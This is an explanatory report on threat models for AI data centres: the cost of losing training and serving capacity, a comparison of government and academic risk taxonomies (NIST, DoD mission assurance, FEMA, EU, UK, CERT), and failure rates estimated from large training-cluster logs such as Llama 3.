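# Threat Models for AI Data Centres: Accidental Failures and Deliberate Attacks

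## What an AI data centre contains and what its loss would cost

An AI data centre is an industrial site that houses, powers and cools the computers on which developers train artificial intelligence models and run them for users. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these sites through satellite images and permits, counts a group of nearby buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. A threat model for such a site lists the events that could damage, stop or corrupt it, or lead to theft from it, and estimates how likely each event is and what it would cost. Some of these events are accidents, such as a burst pipe or a mistyped command, and others are deliberate attacks. Both can have the same physical result; for example, a storm or a saboteur could bring down the line that supplies a site's power. In either case, the estimate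 has to start from an inventory of the site and the cost of losing it.

### The parts of the site

Most accelerators, the chips that do the bulk of AI computation, are graphics processing units (GPUs). A server holds several accelerators, and servers sit in racks. Each rack has a unit that distributes power and a switch that connects it to the network (Pilz and Heim, 2023, *Compute at Scale*). *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), an unusually detailed account published by Meta, describes a 150-megawatt (MW) data centre with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs in five buildings. Each building has four data halls, and each hall is a failure domain, meaning a block of equipment that can fail together without causing neighbouring blocks to fail. If the GPUs were spread evenly, each hall would hold about 4,000, a twentieth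 of the total.

Two networks join these machines. The back-end network links the accelerators to one another through three layers of switches, at 800 gigabits per second for each GPU, and lets one machine read and write another's memory directly. The front-end network is ordinary Ethernet at a quarter of that speed. Ardestani and colleagues consider it impractical to move compute racks after installation, because technicians would have to lay much of the fibre again. An operator who loses a hall therefore cannot easily move the surviving racks into an empty room.

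Storage holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are saved states from which a training run can restart. If a site loses its storage, its accelerators have no data to process, even if they are all intact. If no other copy of the checkpoints exists, the run must start over.

Electricity reaches the racks through a tree of devices. At Meta's site, each main switchboard carries about 3 MW and feeds smaller switchboards, which feed panels of up to 197.5 kilowatts (kW), which feed the racks. About 13 per cent of the main switchboards had less than 50 kW of planned headroom, under 2 per cent of their rating. If the grid fails, Pilz and Heim write, batteries usually carry a data centre for the first minutes, then diesel generators take over. Cooling draws on the same supply and uses 10 to 30 per cent of the electricity, according to Pilz and Heim. Evaporative cooling towers also need a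 constant flow of water.

The control systems that run power, cooling, doors and fire suppression are called operational technology. They overlap with ordinary software. For example, a Meta program called Dimmer reads the load on each power device every second, averages the readings over seven seconds, and lowers the accelerators' power limits when the load nears 97 per cent of what the device can carry. A bug in such a program, or a false sensor reading, could slow a training run needlessly or let a breaker trip. Safety systems can also cause damage. When Iranian drones struck Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, fire suppression caused further damage with water, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026).

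Staff belong in the inventory too. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a qualitative model of competition between states, lists a skilled workforce with accelerators, electricity and water among the inputs that an adversary might try to degrade. It notes that training more skilled workers is slow and expensive for a country.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a single commercial drive. Copying the weights leaves the original file in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

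### Training and serving

The same hardware does two kinds of work, training and serving. Training adjusts a model's weights over a very large number of steps. Serving, also called inference, runs the finished model to answer users' requests. A broken cable affects the two quite differently.

In a large training job, every accelerator works on its share of the current step, and none can start the next step until all have finished and the system has combined their results (*A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers*, 2026). The whole job therefore runs only as fast as its slowest chip. To recover *P* watts from a job on *N* GPUs at Meta, Ardestani and colleagues prefer to cut each GPU's power by *P/N*, because a deeper cut to only a few would leave the rest waiting.

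A chip that stops completely can halt the training job. Good training software limits the damage, and Meta's planners assume software that handles GPU failures robustly, but some stoppages are hard to detect. *Mycroft* (2025), a study of faults in training clusters, describes "gray failures", in which one communication operation gets stuck and training halts without an immediate alert. The processors then sit idle until someone discovers the problem and restarts the job. The time lost in a full stop is the time spent on work since the last checkpoint, plus the time taken to notice the failure and restart the job. Multiplying this total by the number of accelerators in the job gives the accelerator-hours lost.

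*LUMEN* (2026) points out that servers that answer users are exposed to the same hardware faults. One failed worker still halts the small group of accelerators that shares a copy of the model with it. But other groups hold copies of the same model and can rerun the interrupted requests, so users see a delay and the operator has less capacity until the failed worker reloads. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) presents a serving system that confines a failure to a single worker. In its developers' own measurements, stalls were up to 160 to 213 times shorter than in existing systems of its type.

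Serving can also move to another site. After the Gulf strikes, most AWS customers resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. AWS could not restore the data and resources that existed only at two of the damaged facilities. Moving therefore requires a copy stored elsewhere and spare machines to run it. A training run that fills an entire campus can rarely move, because its owner would need to keep a second cluster of similar size idle.

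### How an AI cluster differs from an ordinary data centre

Size is the most visible difference. In 2023 Pilz and Heim put a typical new data centre at about 20 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists three sites at roughly 40 to 50 times that figure as of November 2026: Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle at about 1,037 MW, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene at about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's figures are estimates of the power available to computing hardware. It expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the true order of the three could be different. Colossus 2 is the largest by computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page.

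A site of this size concentrates scarce chips in one place. Epoch AI (2026) projects that Colossus 2 will cost $58.0 billion when complete and hold the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia H100 GPUs. Even an owner with enough money may be unable to replace lost chips. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian company Yandex. The supercomputers there ran on Nvidia A100 chips, which the Council on Foreign Relations says Russia will struggle to replace.

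Power demand also changes much faster in a training cluster than at an ordinary cloud site. A cloud site runs millions of small jobs whose ups and downs cancel out, so its demand drifts over minutes or hours. In a training cluster the accelerators all pause at once. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while it computes and 7 MW while it communicates, and that the drop takes milliseconds. A fast gas turbine changes its output by 10 to 20 MW a minute, so a single one would need well over a minute to follow. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that such swings recur every one to twenty seconds, and *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts the steepest ramps at hundreds of megawatts per second. Jensen and colleagues are promoting their own remedy, a battery system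 for each rack, but Meta's engineers report the same problem from a working site. They warn that these swings, which occur in normal operation, can endanger the stability of the grid and may damage the site's own power equipment. They run dummy calculations to keep the chips busy during pauses, which reduces performance by less than 3 per cent.

The same density also makes AI racks hard to cool. Jensen and colleagues put racks of ordinary processors at around 30 kW and AI racks at above 100 kW. A single GB200 can draw 1.2 kW, which is more heat than air cooling can safely remove, so liquid has to run to the chips. Meta's building had no chilled water, and the company put two racks of cooling equipment beside every compute rack. Clancy and Naugle conclude that older data centres may need substantial upgrades before they can house such machines, so an empty hall in a conventional data centre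 is of limited use after a disaster.

The last difference is that months of computing across the whole site produce one set of weights, which is small enough to copy and useful to anyone with enough accelerators to run it.

### An example campus and the price of a lost day

Suppose a campus has 100,000 accelerators, all in one training cluster, and an hour of one accelerator's time is worth $2. A stoppage would then cost $200,000 an hour, $4.8 million a day, or about $1.75 billion a year, excluding the cost of replacing hardware.

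All of these inputs are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not data from a real site. The campus is large but no longer exceptional. Epoch AI dates the first site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s to September 2024. It finds that the record has doubled about every seven months since that summer, reaching the equivalent of roughly 760,000 H100s by late May 2026. At Meta's ratio of electrical power to chips, the campus would need about 180 MW. The $2 price is what the owner would otherwise earn, or pay to rent the same capacity. Doubling it doubles every figure above. The assumption of a single cluster matters more than the price, because many real sites divide their machines among several jobs and users, and a fault in one job leaves the others running.

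If the campus loses one of its twenty halls and the training job can restart on the other nineteen, the loss is about $240,000 a day. If the job cannot restart, because the hall contained a switch layer or storage that the others depend on, the loss is the full $4.8 million a day. Which of these happens depends on the site's layout and the quality of its software, not on the cause of the failure. The price of the broken part is also a poor guide to the loss. Epoch AI's projection for Colossus 2 works out at about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, including its share of the building, so a dead chip that halts the cluster for one hour costs the owner about six times as much in idle time as in hardware. If the whole campus were destroyed, replacement would be the larger cost. Rebuilding at the same rate would cost about $3.2 billion, on top of the months or years of lost computing.

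### The vocabulary of risk

To turn these prices into a threat model, analysts need separate terms for causes and effects. Most of the commonly used terms appear in the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) from NIST, the US government's standards agency.

A threat event is a harmful event, and a threat source is whatever can start it, such as an attacker, a fault, a mistake or a storm. In NIST's example, the threat event is a server going offline, and the source could be a flood of hostile traffic, a malicious administrator, an honest administrator's error, a hardware fault or a power failure. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a source do damage, such as relying on a single pump to cool two halls.

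Likelihood combines the estimated chance that the event starts within a stated period with the estimated chance that it then does harm. Analysts can work from past records for accidents, but for attacks they have to judge the attacker's intent, capability and choice of target, which is much weaker evidence. Consequence, which NIST calls impact, is the size of the harm. Risk is a function of likelihood and consequence, and NIST leaves the choice of function to the organisation.

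The simplest way to combine likelihood and cost is to multiply them. In an invented example, the campus has a 20 per cent chance each year of a long grid failure, and one in four such failures outlasts the generators' fuel and stops the cluster for two days, at a cost of $9.6 million. The expected loss is 0.20 × 0.25 × $9.6 million, or $480,000 a year. Here the threat source may be a storm, the threat event is the loss of grid power, and the vulnerability is the small fuel tank. A known weakness of this method is that it gives the same figure for an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year and a cost of $480 million, though few owners would treat the two risks alike.

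Consequences also differ in kind. The US federal standard *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* sets out three objectives for information. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see it, and a data centre loses confidentiality when someone copies its model weights. Integrity means that information is not improperly changed or destroyed. Silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error, breaches integrity if it spoils the weights during training. An intruder who alters the training data also breaches integrity. Availability means "timely and reliable access to and use of information", as Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* page quotes the standard. A power cut that stops the cluster is a loss of availability. The three terms fit files better than buildings and machines, and a crushed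 accelerator has to count as lost availability because neither of the other terms fits it better.

The price of a lost day is a good measure only for losses of availability. It can also be applied to integrity: if engineers on the example campus discover that ten days of training relied on corrupted results and go back to an older checkpoint, they lose $48 million of work even though no machine stopped. It does not work for confidentiality, because a thief who copies the model's weights causes no downtime. Those weights are the campus's most valuable product, and ninety days of training to produce them uses $432 million of computing, but a risk register that recorded only downtime would list their theft as a loss of zero. NIST lets an organisation avoid this problem by recording risk as several separate values instead of one.

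## Choosing a classification of threats

Once an operator has inventoried its site and priced each kind of loss, it can list what might cause those losses. Government agencies and researchers have published several classifications that can help, though none is specific to AI data centres. These classifications have different starting points. NIST distinguishes between assessments that start from threats, from vulnerabilities, or from assets and the impact of losing them, and an organisation may use more than one. The starting point determines what evidence the analyst looks for and which events are easy to overlook.

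### NIST's four types of threat source

NIST wrote its guide for US federal information systems and encourages private companies to use it too. The guide divides threat sources into four types. Adversarial sources are people or organisations that intend harm, such as lone outsiders, insiders with different levels of access, competitors, suppliers and nation-states. Accidental sources are users and administrators who make mistakes in their everyday work. Structural sources are equipment, software and building systems that fail because of age, exhausted resources or conditions beyond their normal limits. Environmental sources are natural and man-made disasters, and failures of infrastructure that the organisation depends on but does not control, such as the electricity grid.

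The type of source determines which evidence the analyst uses to estimate likelihood. For attackers, the analyst judges intent, capability and targeting, which is how deliberately the attacker has picked out this organisation. For the other three types, the analyst uses past records and other data. If an event is almost certain to happen within the period under study, the analyst can use its expected frequency.

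Past incidents are a better guide to accidental failures than to attacks. Suppose the twenty halls of the example campus have had six burst coolant pipes in three years. That is six bursts in 60 hall-years, or an average of two a year across the campus, and the engineers can compare this rate with the record at other sites. Suppose also that no intruder has ever reached the cooling controls. The same arithmetic gives a rate of zero, but this is very weak evidence that the risk is low, because attackers choose when to act and may have had no reason to act until the campus began to train a valuable model. Attackers also change their targets and methods in response to defences, so a record of past attacks goes out of date faster than a record of burst pipes.

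NIST provides a five-level scale for each of the three qualities of attackers. An attacker with very low capability has very limited resources and expertise, while one with very high capability can keep up several coordinated attacks. The targeting scale runs from attackers who may have no particular organisation in mind to those who have studied one organisation closely, including specific employees and suppliers. NIST rates accidents, faults and disasters only by the range of their effects, from few or none of the organisation's computing resources to almost all of them.

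Each level also has a numerical score, from 0–4 for the lowest to 96–100 for the highest. The scores only rank the levels, and NIST's glossary describes numbers of this kind as having no fixed meaning in other contexts. An attacker who scores 90 for capability does not have a 90 per cent chance of success, and multiplying 90 by the $4.8 million cost of a lost day would produce a meaningless figure. Multiplying the rate of burst pipes by the cost of a burst, however, gives the expected cost of bursts over time.

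NIST's guide classifies physical attacks inconsistently. The main text groups hostile physical attacks with hostile cyber attacks. The appendix, however, defines adversarial sources as those that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on computer systems, and it lists bombing among the environmental disasters, next to earthquakes. An analyst who followed the appendix would rate a drone strike only by the range of its effects, without considering who might launch one or why, which would be a poor way to plan for a repeat of the drone strikes on AWS in the Gulf. NIST offers the taxonomy as a starting point for organisations to adapt, so an operator can move bombing to the adversarial group. The operator would also need to reword the intent scale, because its top level describes an attacker who works through a presence in the victim's information systems or infrastructure, which a drone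 crew does not need.

The line between structural and environmental failures depends on control, which in practice often means ownership. A site's own power supply is structural, and the public grid is environmental. If the example campus replaced its grid connection with its own gas power station, generator failures would change from environmental to structural, although the racks would lose power in the same way. The new label would convey some information, since the campus would hold the generator's maintenance records and could repair it. But two companies could report very different shares of structural failures simply because one owns more of its power supply. The names are also confusing, because the structural type includes cooling equipment in a subgroup called "environmental controls".

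Many losses have more than one source. A heatwave may push the chillers to their limit on the same afternoon that a technician silences an alarm and a worn pump fails. No single threat category fits this event. For such cases NIST uses threat scenarios, which are ordered series of events that the analyst attributes to one or more sources. NIST considers scenarios more useful than pairing each threat with one vulnerability, partly because some weaknesses matter only after another has caused harm. In this example, the silenced alarm would be harmless if the pump kept running.

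### The Defense Department's mission assurance process

The US Department of Defense starts from its missions and works back to the assets those missions need. Its *Mission Assurance Construct* (2018), an instruction amended in 2022, divides the work into identification, assessment, risk management and monitoring. The department now uses the name Department of War, as on its index page, *DoW Instructions*, but its older documents keep the former name.

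Identification begins with a mission, which the responsible officials break down into tasks and then into the capabilities each task requires. They set a standard for how much of each capability they need, where and when. Other parts of the department then name the assets that provide each capability. These can be people, buildings, machines, software or information, and private or foreign organisations may own them. A commercial AI data centre could therefore become a critical military asset if a mission came to depend on it. A company could use the same method. If its mission is to finish a training run by June, one capability might be 100,000 accelerators working in step for ninety days, and the assets would include the back-end network, the checkpoint storage and the cooling plant.

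The department calls an asset a task critical asset if its loss would seriously damage a capability and cause the mission to fail or severely degrade. It accepts four grounds for this label, and each has a close parallel in an AI cluster:

- The asset has no substitute. The only storage system that holds a run's checkpoints is an example.
- The asset belongs to a group that works only as a whole. The department's example is four locomotives that are all necessary to move the required cargo, and it records them as one asset. A training job that stops when any hall drops out would count as one asset for the same reason.
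- A substitute exists but already has other essential work, like a second cluster that is busy serving users.
- A substitute exists but has never passed an operational test. A backup site that has never restarted a training run from a checkpoint would not count as a backup.

Task critical assets fall into three tiers. Losing a Tier 1 asset makes a strategic mission fail, while losing a Tier 2 asset severely degrades the mission. A Tier 3 asset supports no strategic mission now, but moves into Tier 1 or Tier 2 when the department assigns it to such a mission. Defense critical assets rank above all three tiers, and losing one could stop or severely degrade several strategic missions. The Secretary of Defense approves their list, which the department aims to keep as short as possible.

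On the example campus, a switch layer that joins all twenty halls would be in Tier 1 for the training run, because losing it costs the full $4.8 million a day. A cooling plant that serves ten of the halls might be in Tier 2 if the job can restart on the other ten. A single hall might not qualify if the other nineteen can keep running. A cluster that stands idle until the company needs it would be in Tier 3. The nearest equivalent of a defense critical asset would be something that several campuses share, such as a cooling control system.

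Local commanders combine an assessment of natural and technical hazards with one of terrorist threats, and use intelligence reports to update the result every year. The department uses a separate rule to rate the threat from rival states. Assessors then look for vulnerabilities to these threats and hazards. They search for single points of failure in the commercial utilities that supply a site, work out how an attacker might approach it, and examine traffic on its networks and control systems. They also consider how easily an attacker could reach and recognise the asset, and how far a failure would spread. Finally, they rate the chance that the asset will fail to meet the mission's requirements as low, moderate, significant or high.

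The department then requires a decision on how to handle the risk to every Tier 1 and Tier 2 asset rated significant or high. Officials can accept the risk, build in redundancy, correct the weakness (which the department calls remediation) or prepare for its consequences (mitigation). The department's example of mitigation is a stock of repair material beside a runway. At a data centre, installing a second cooling pump would be remediation, and keeping a spare pump in a storeroom with a rehearsed plan for fitting it would be mitigation.

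The department also separates the owner of a mission from the owner of an asset and has a board to settle disputes between them. This distinction is useful when an AI developer rents its campus from a cloud company. The developer knows what a lost day of training costs, but the cloud company decides how many pumps to install. If the two never discuss that cost, the cloud company may base its protection of the cooling plant on the plant's price, which could be far less than the cost of the training time lost when it fails.

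In the monitoring step, everyone involved tracks how the risks to their missions change. The department confirms its Tier 1 and Tier 2 lists every year and repeats the full identification process every three years. Its assessors visit locations with defense critical assets every three years and those with Tier 1 assets every five, and they can wait seven years between visits to some Tier 2 assets. These intervals suit runways and ports better than AI clusters. If the computing power of the largest AI site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow by a factor of about 35 in three years, and the site that assessors visited at the start of that period might no longer be among the company's most important.

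### What "threat" and "hazard" mean

These documents define "threat" differently, so an operator who borrows from several of them has to check which meaning each one uses. The Department of Defense's *Mission Assurance (MA)* (2016), the directive behind the process, defines a threat as "An adversary having the intent, capability, and opportunity to cause loss or damage." That definition excludes a hurricane, which NIST's guide would count as a threat because it includes any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through its information systems.

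The directive refers readers to the Department of Defense's *DoD Emergency Management (EM) Program* (2017) for the meaning of "hazard". This programme covers "natural, technological, and human-caused hazards and threats" in a single system. The department has extended its criteria for judging bases, which once applied only to terrorism, to all of these events. The programme also has a common method for scoring hazards and threats, so mission assurance staff can keep the two terms separate and still compare a flood with a bomb.

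Other parts of the department use "threat" and "hazard" differently. The Department of Defense's *Military Installation Resilience* (2024) defines "all hazards" as extreme weather, climate change, cyber threats to building control systems, and other natural or human-induced hazards. An intruder who shuts down a base's cooling pumps through their control system is therefore a threat under the mission assurance directive but a hazard under the resilience instruction. The Department of the Army's *Army Emergency Management Program* (2012) has a third usage, "natural, technological, and terrorism hazards", which counts terrorism as a hazard.

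The wording also changes with politics. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Drops ‘Climate Change’ Language While Fortifying Bases* (April 2026) reported that the Pentagon was abandoning the term "climate change", which appears in the 2024 definition. The physical danger has not changed. At Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, where a hurricane did nearly $5 billion of damage in 2018, builders are still designing roofs for winds up to 165 miles an hour and raising new buildings to stay dry through 75 years of sea-level rise.

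Government documents define "threat" and "hazard" differently, which can distort a threat model. If a company's security team lists threats and its facilities team lists hazards, each using a different document, an intruder in the cooling controls could appear on both lists and be counted twice. If each team assumed that the other was responsible, the intruder would appear on neither. The simplest way to prevent this is to agree on definitions before either team starts its list. One workable set keeps NIST's broad meaning of "threat source", defines a hazard as a threat source without hostile intent, and defines an attack as a harmful event that someone causes on purpose. "All-hazards" remains an exception, because planners use it for an approach that covers attacks as well as accidents and natural events.

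### Civil doctrine in the United States, Europe and Britain

Civil authorities use broader categories because they plan for whole regions and many industries. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sorts dangers into natural, technological (accidents and failures of systems or structures) and human-caused (deliberate acts of an adversary). A technician who accidentally closes the wrong valve has therefore started a technological incident, not a human-caused one. The Defense Department's resilience instruction nearly reverses this usage, because its example of a human-induced hazard is a wildfire.

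The European Union's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities requires member states to assess natural and man-made risks to essential services, including accidents, natural disasters, public health emergencies and antagonistic threats such as terrorism. NIST's taxonomy has no separate entry for public health emergencies, but they matter to a site that depends on a few specialised technicians. An epidemic could leave nobody available to repair the next fault, even if it damaged no equipment. The directive covers providers of data centre services as part of digital infrastructure, although most of their detailed obligations come from a separate EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2.

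The British government's National Risk Register divides risks into malicious and non-malicious. As in NIST's guide, the division affects the estimates. The 2023 edition gives the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of non-malicious risks over five, presumably because intentions are harder to predict than hazards such as weather. Anyone copying these figures into a company's risk register must first convert them to a common period. A 5 per cent chance is about 1 per cent a year if it covers five years, but about 2.5 per cent a year if it covers two.

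In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, a status that energy and water systems already had. The designation reflects how critical data centres are, so it is closer to the mission assurance tiers than to a list of threats. It is much coarser than the tiers, however, because it applies to data centres as a sector and does not help an operator decide whether to prioritise the switches or the cooling plant.

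### Sorting by origin and by loss

*A Taxonomy of Operational Cyber Security Risks* (2010), by Cebula and Young of the CERT Program, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University, sorts risks first by where the failure arises. Its four classes are actions of people, failures of systems and technology, failed internal processes, and external events. Sabotage and honest mistakes both belong to the actions of people and are separated only in that class's subdivisions: deliberate acts, inadvertent acts, and inaction, such as a failure to respond because nobody with the right skills was on duty.

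The CERT taxonomy's class of failed internal processes has no direct counterpart among NIST's four types. If a company never wrote a procedure for checking valves after maintenance, a NIST analyst would record the technician's mistake as the source and might note the missing procedure as a vulnerability. In the CERT taxonomy, the missing procedure can be the risk. Classifying it this way helps a manager, because a new procedure protects against mistakes by every technician, not just the one who would otherwise be retrained.

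Mogilevsky, Lee and Yurcik, in *Defining a Comprehensive Threat Model for High Performance Computational Clusters* (2005), sorted threats by whether the owner loses confidentiality, integrity or availability. They argued that computing clusters pose different security problems from ordinary networks. Of these schemes, theirs concerns machines most like an AI cluster, though it is two decades old and clusters were far smaller then.

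### One cooling failure in every scheme

Suppose the coolant stops flowing in one hall of the example campus and the accelerators shut down to prevent heat damage. The table lists four possible causes of this failure and the label each would receive.

| Scheme | A pump wears out | A technician closes the wrong valve | An intruder stops the pumps through the control system | The public water main fails |
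|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Structural | Accidental | Adversarial | Environmental |
| Department of Defense, mission assurance | Hazard | Hazard | Threat | Hazard |
| Department of Defense, installation resilience | Unclear | Human-induced hazard | Hazard (cyber threat to control systems) | Unclear |
| FEMA | Technological | Technological | Human-caused | Technological |
| EU directive on critical entities | Accident | Accident | Antagonistic threat | Accident |
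| UK National Risk Register | Non-malicious | Non-malicious | Malicious | Non-malicious |
| CERT taxonomy | Systems and technology | People, inadvertent | People, deliberate | External event |
| 2005 cluster model | Availability | Availability | Availability | Availability |

Some of these labels are a matter of judgement. The two entries are marked "unclear" because the definition they rely on covers natural and human-induced hazards but doesn't mention equipment that wears out. The water main break would count as a natural hazard in several schemes if an earthquake had caused it, and as an attack if a saboteur had.

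Only NIST's guide and the CERT taxonomy give each of the four causes a different label. The civil schemes separate the intruder from everything else, which suits a government that must decide whether to involve the police or the intelligence services. The label "availability" applies in every column because the owner loses the same thing each time. The mission assurance tiers would also be the same in every column, since they depend on the hall's importance to the training run.

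### Which scheme suits which purpose

NIST's four types are the best basis for a list of causes, because each type requires different evidence. Maintenance logs help to assess worn pumps, records of past mistakes help with closed valves, and the water company's history of outages helps with the main. For the intruder, the analyst must judge capability, intent and targeting. However, the scheme doesn't show which asset to examine first. A team could fill hundreds of rows with causes and spend as long on a lobby printer as on the switches that the training job depends on.

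The mission assurance process avoids that waste. It also exposes false backups, because it does not count untested substitutes. Its main defect for an AI company is that its tiers do not cover the theft of model weights by copying. The tiers rank an asset by what happens after its "loss, incapacitation, or disruption", and copying a file causes none of these. Taken literally, they would give high priority to the storage system as equipment and none to the secrecy of its contents. The Defense Department has separate programmes for protecting information, which a company that borrowed only the tiers would leave out.

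The 2005 model covers theft directly under confidentiality, one of its three headings. It is useful for checking a finished list of threats. If every entry concerns availability, the analyst has probably overlooked threats to the weights and the training data. However, the model cannot be used to estimate likelihood, because a heading such as "availability" includes both worn pumps and attacks by hostile states, and no single body of evidence applies to both.

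The CERT taxonomy is most useful after an incident or an audit, when managers want to know which part of the organisation needs to change. Its broad classes are little help in planning against attackers. A company that counted incidents only by these classes would group saboteurs with careless technicians under "actions of people", even though training that reduces mistakes would not stop a saboteur.

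The FEMA, EU and UK categories are mainly useful for dealing with public authorities. A company that wants help from emergency services, or has to report to a regulator, will need to describe its risks in those terms. The categories are too coarse for running a site, though. For example, "non-malicious" covers a flood, a software bug and a mistyped command, which need three different protections.

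All the schemes that sort threats by intent or origin are hard to apply when an incident begins, because the operator usually knows what it has lost but not why. Staff can apply the mission assurance tiers and the 2005 model immediately, but they may need to wait for an investigation before choosing a label such as "adversarial" or "technological". Requiring them to name a cause immediately encourages them to choose the most familiar one, usually an equipment fault, so they could record an attack that stopped the pumps as ordinary wear. A register should therefore allow "cause unknown" and let staff correct it later.

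An AI company can combine these schemes, using the mission assurance questions to rank its assets, NIST's types to list the causes that threaten each one, and the three security objectives to describe the loss. The entry for the intruder in the cooling controls could then be "cooling plant for ten halls; Tier 2; adversarial; availability". The entry for stolen weights would be "weights file; adversarial; confidentiality". It would need its own value in place of a tier, because the tiers measure only what stops working. Misuse of a working model fits these schemes even less easily, and researchers have created separate categories for AI risks of that kind.

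## Estimating equipment faults, software faults and human error

Equipment faults, software faults and human error are the easiest parts of a threat model to estimate, because large clusters stop often and their operators log each stoppage. Planners can use these logs to estimate a failure rate for the example campus and decide how often to save its training run. The logs are much less useful for estimating the loss of a whole site, because that is rare. The best evidence on such losses comes from surveys and a few well-documented cases.

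### From a log to a rate

The failure rate for chips, like the earlier one for burst pipes, is the number of failures divided by the exposure, but the exposure is measured in GPU-hours instead of hall-years. The best-known record is in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for work such as firmware upgrades, and the other 419 were unexpected. Since 54 days is 1,296 hours, the job had an unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours on average. The exposure was 16,384 × 1,296, or about 21 million GPU-hours, which gives one unexpected interruption for every 51,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running a single GPU for 5.8 years.

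The analyst has to decide what counts as a failure before counting. *TrainMover* (2024) gives 2.7 hours between failures for the same job, probably because that figure includes the planned stops.

Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 72. Software bugs caused 54, network switches and cables 35, and unplanned server maintenance 32. (Meta's paper gives the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1 per cent, but 148 out of 419 is 35 per cent, so the counts are safer to use.) Automatic systems handled nearly all of these interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. The job spent more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time on useful training.

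A rate based on a large count is more reliable than one based on a small count. If failures are independent, chance alone typically moves a count up or down by about its square root. For 419 interruptions that is about 20, or 5 per cent. Power supplies caused only three, so chance could easily have halved or doubled that number. A count of zero also helps to limit the plausible rate. If an event happens three times on average over a given exposure, the chance of seeing none is only about 5 per cent. An analyst who finds no battery fires in 60 hall-years can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3 in 60 hall-years. At a rate just below that limit, the twenty halls of the example campus would still average about one fire a year.

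### Newer records

The most detailed recent figures also come from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. The equivalent figure for Llama 3 is 3.8, assuming the usual eight GPUs per server, so the rate fell by about 40 per cent. Useful training took up 95 to 97 per cent of the time.

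Faulty GPU computation used to be the most common cause of interruptions, but it fell to 50 of 678. The engineers credit fixes for particular faults and quickly removing malfunctioning GPUs. High-bandwidth memory now causes the most interruptions, at 155. Devices on the PCIe bus, which connects a server's processor to its other components, caused 122, and cooling caused only two. Drive failures increased because a firmware bug switched drives to read-only mode. Such faults are not independent, because every drive with the same firmware has the same bug.

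Results from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, are similar. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 97 per cent effective training time over three months on 9,600 of ByteDance's GPUs. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), memory errors accounted for 38.9 per cent of the faults that ByteDance classified in clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs.

Counts of interruptions leave out periods when a job slows down but doesn't stop. *MCCL* (2026) cites an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion. An operator that logs only interruptions will therefore underestimate the computing time it loses.

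### Why larger clusters fail more often

A synchronous training job stops when any one of its chips fails. If each chip runs for an average of *m* hours between failures, and the chips fail independently, a job on *N* chips runs for an average of *m/N* hours, so doubling the number of chips halves the time between failures. At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, a job on 100,000 chips would fail about every 30 minutes and would have about a one-in-seven chance of running for an hour without stopping.

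The same arithmetic applies to cables. *MCCL* repeats an estimate that a 100,000-GPU job would fail within half an hour even if each link between a network card and its switch lasted five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, and dividing that by 100,000 gives about 26 minutes.

Thirty minutes is therefore a reasonable first guess for the example campus, but it is based on a single job. The table below converts other published rates to the campus's size. A survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), gives the figures for BLOOM and OPT, two earlier language models. The K2 figure comes from its developers' report, *LLM360 K2* (2025), and *TrainMover* cites the figure for Meta's 1,024-GPU jobs.

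| Job | GPUs | Recorded failures | GPU-hours per failure | Time between failures on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 GPU failures a week | 32,000–65,000 | 19–39 minutes |
| K2 | 480 | Hardware trouble almost weekly | About 81,000 | About 48 minutes |
| OPT | 992 | More than 40 in two weeks | Under 8,300 | Under 5 minutes |
| Meta, smaller jobs | 1,024 | One every 7.9 hours | 8,100 | 5 minutes |
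| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 51,000 | 30 minutes |
| Meta, 2026 | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | 83,000 | 50 minutes |
| Meta, 2026 | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 30,000 | 18 minutes |

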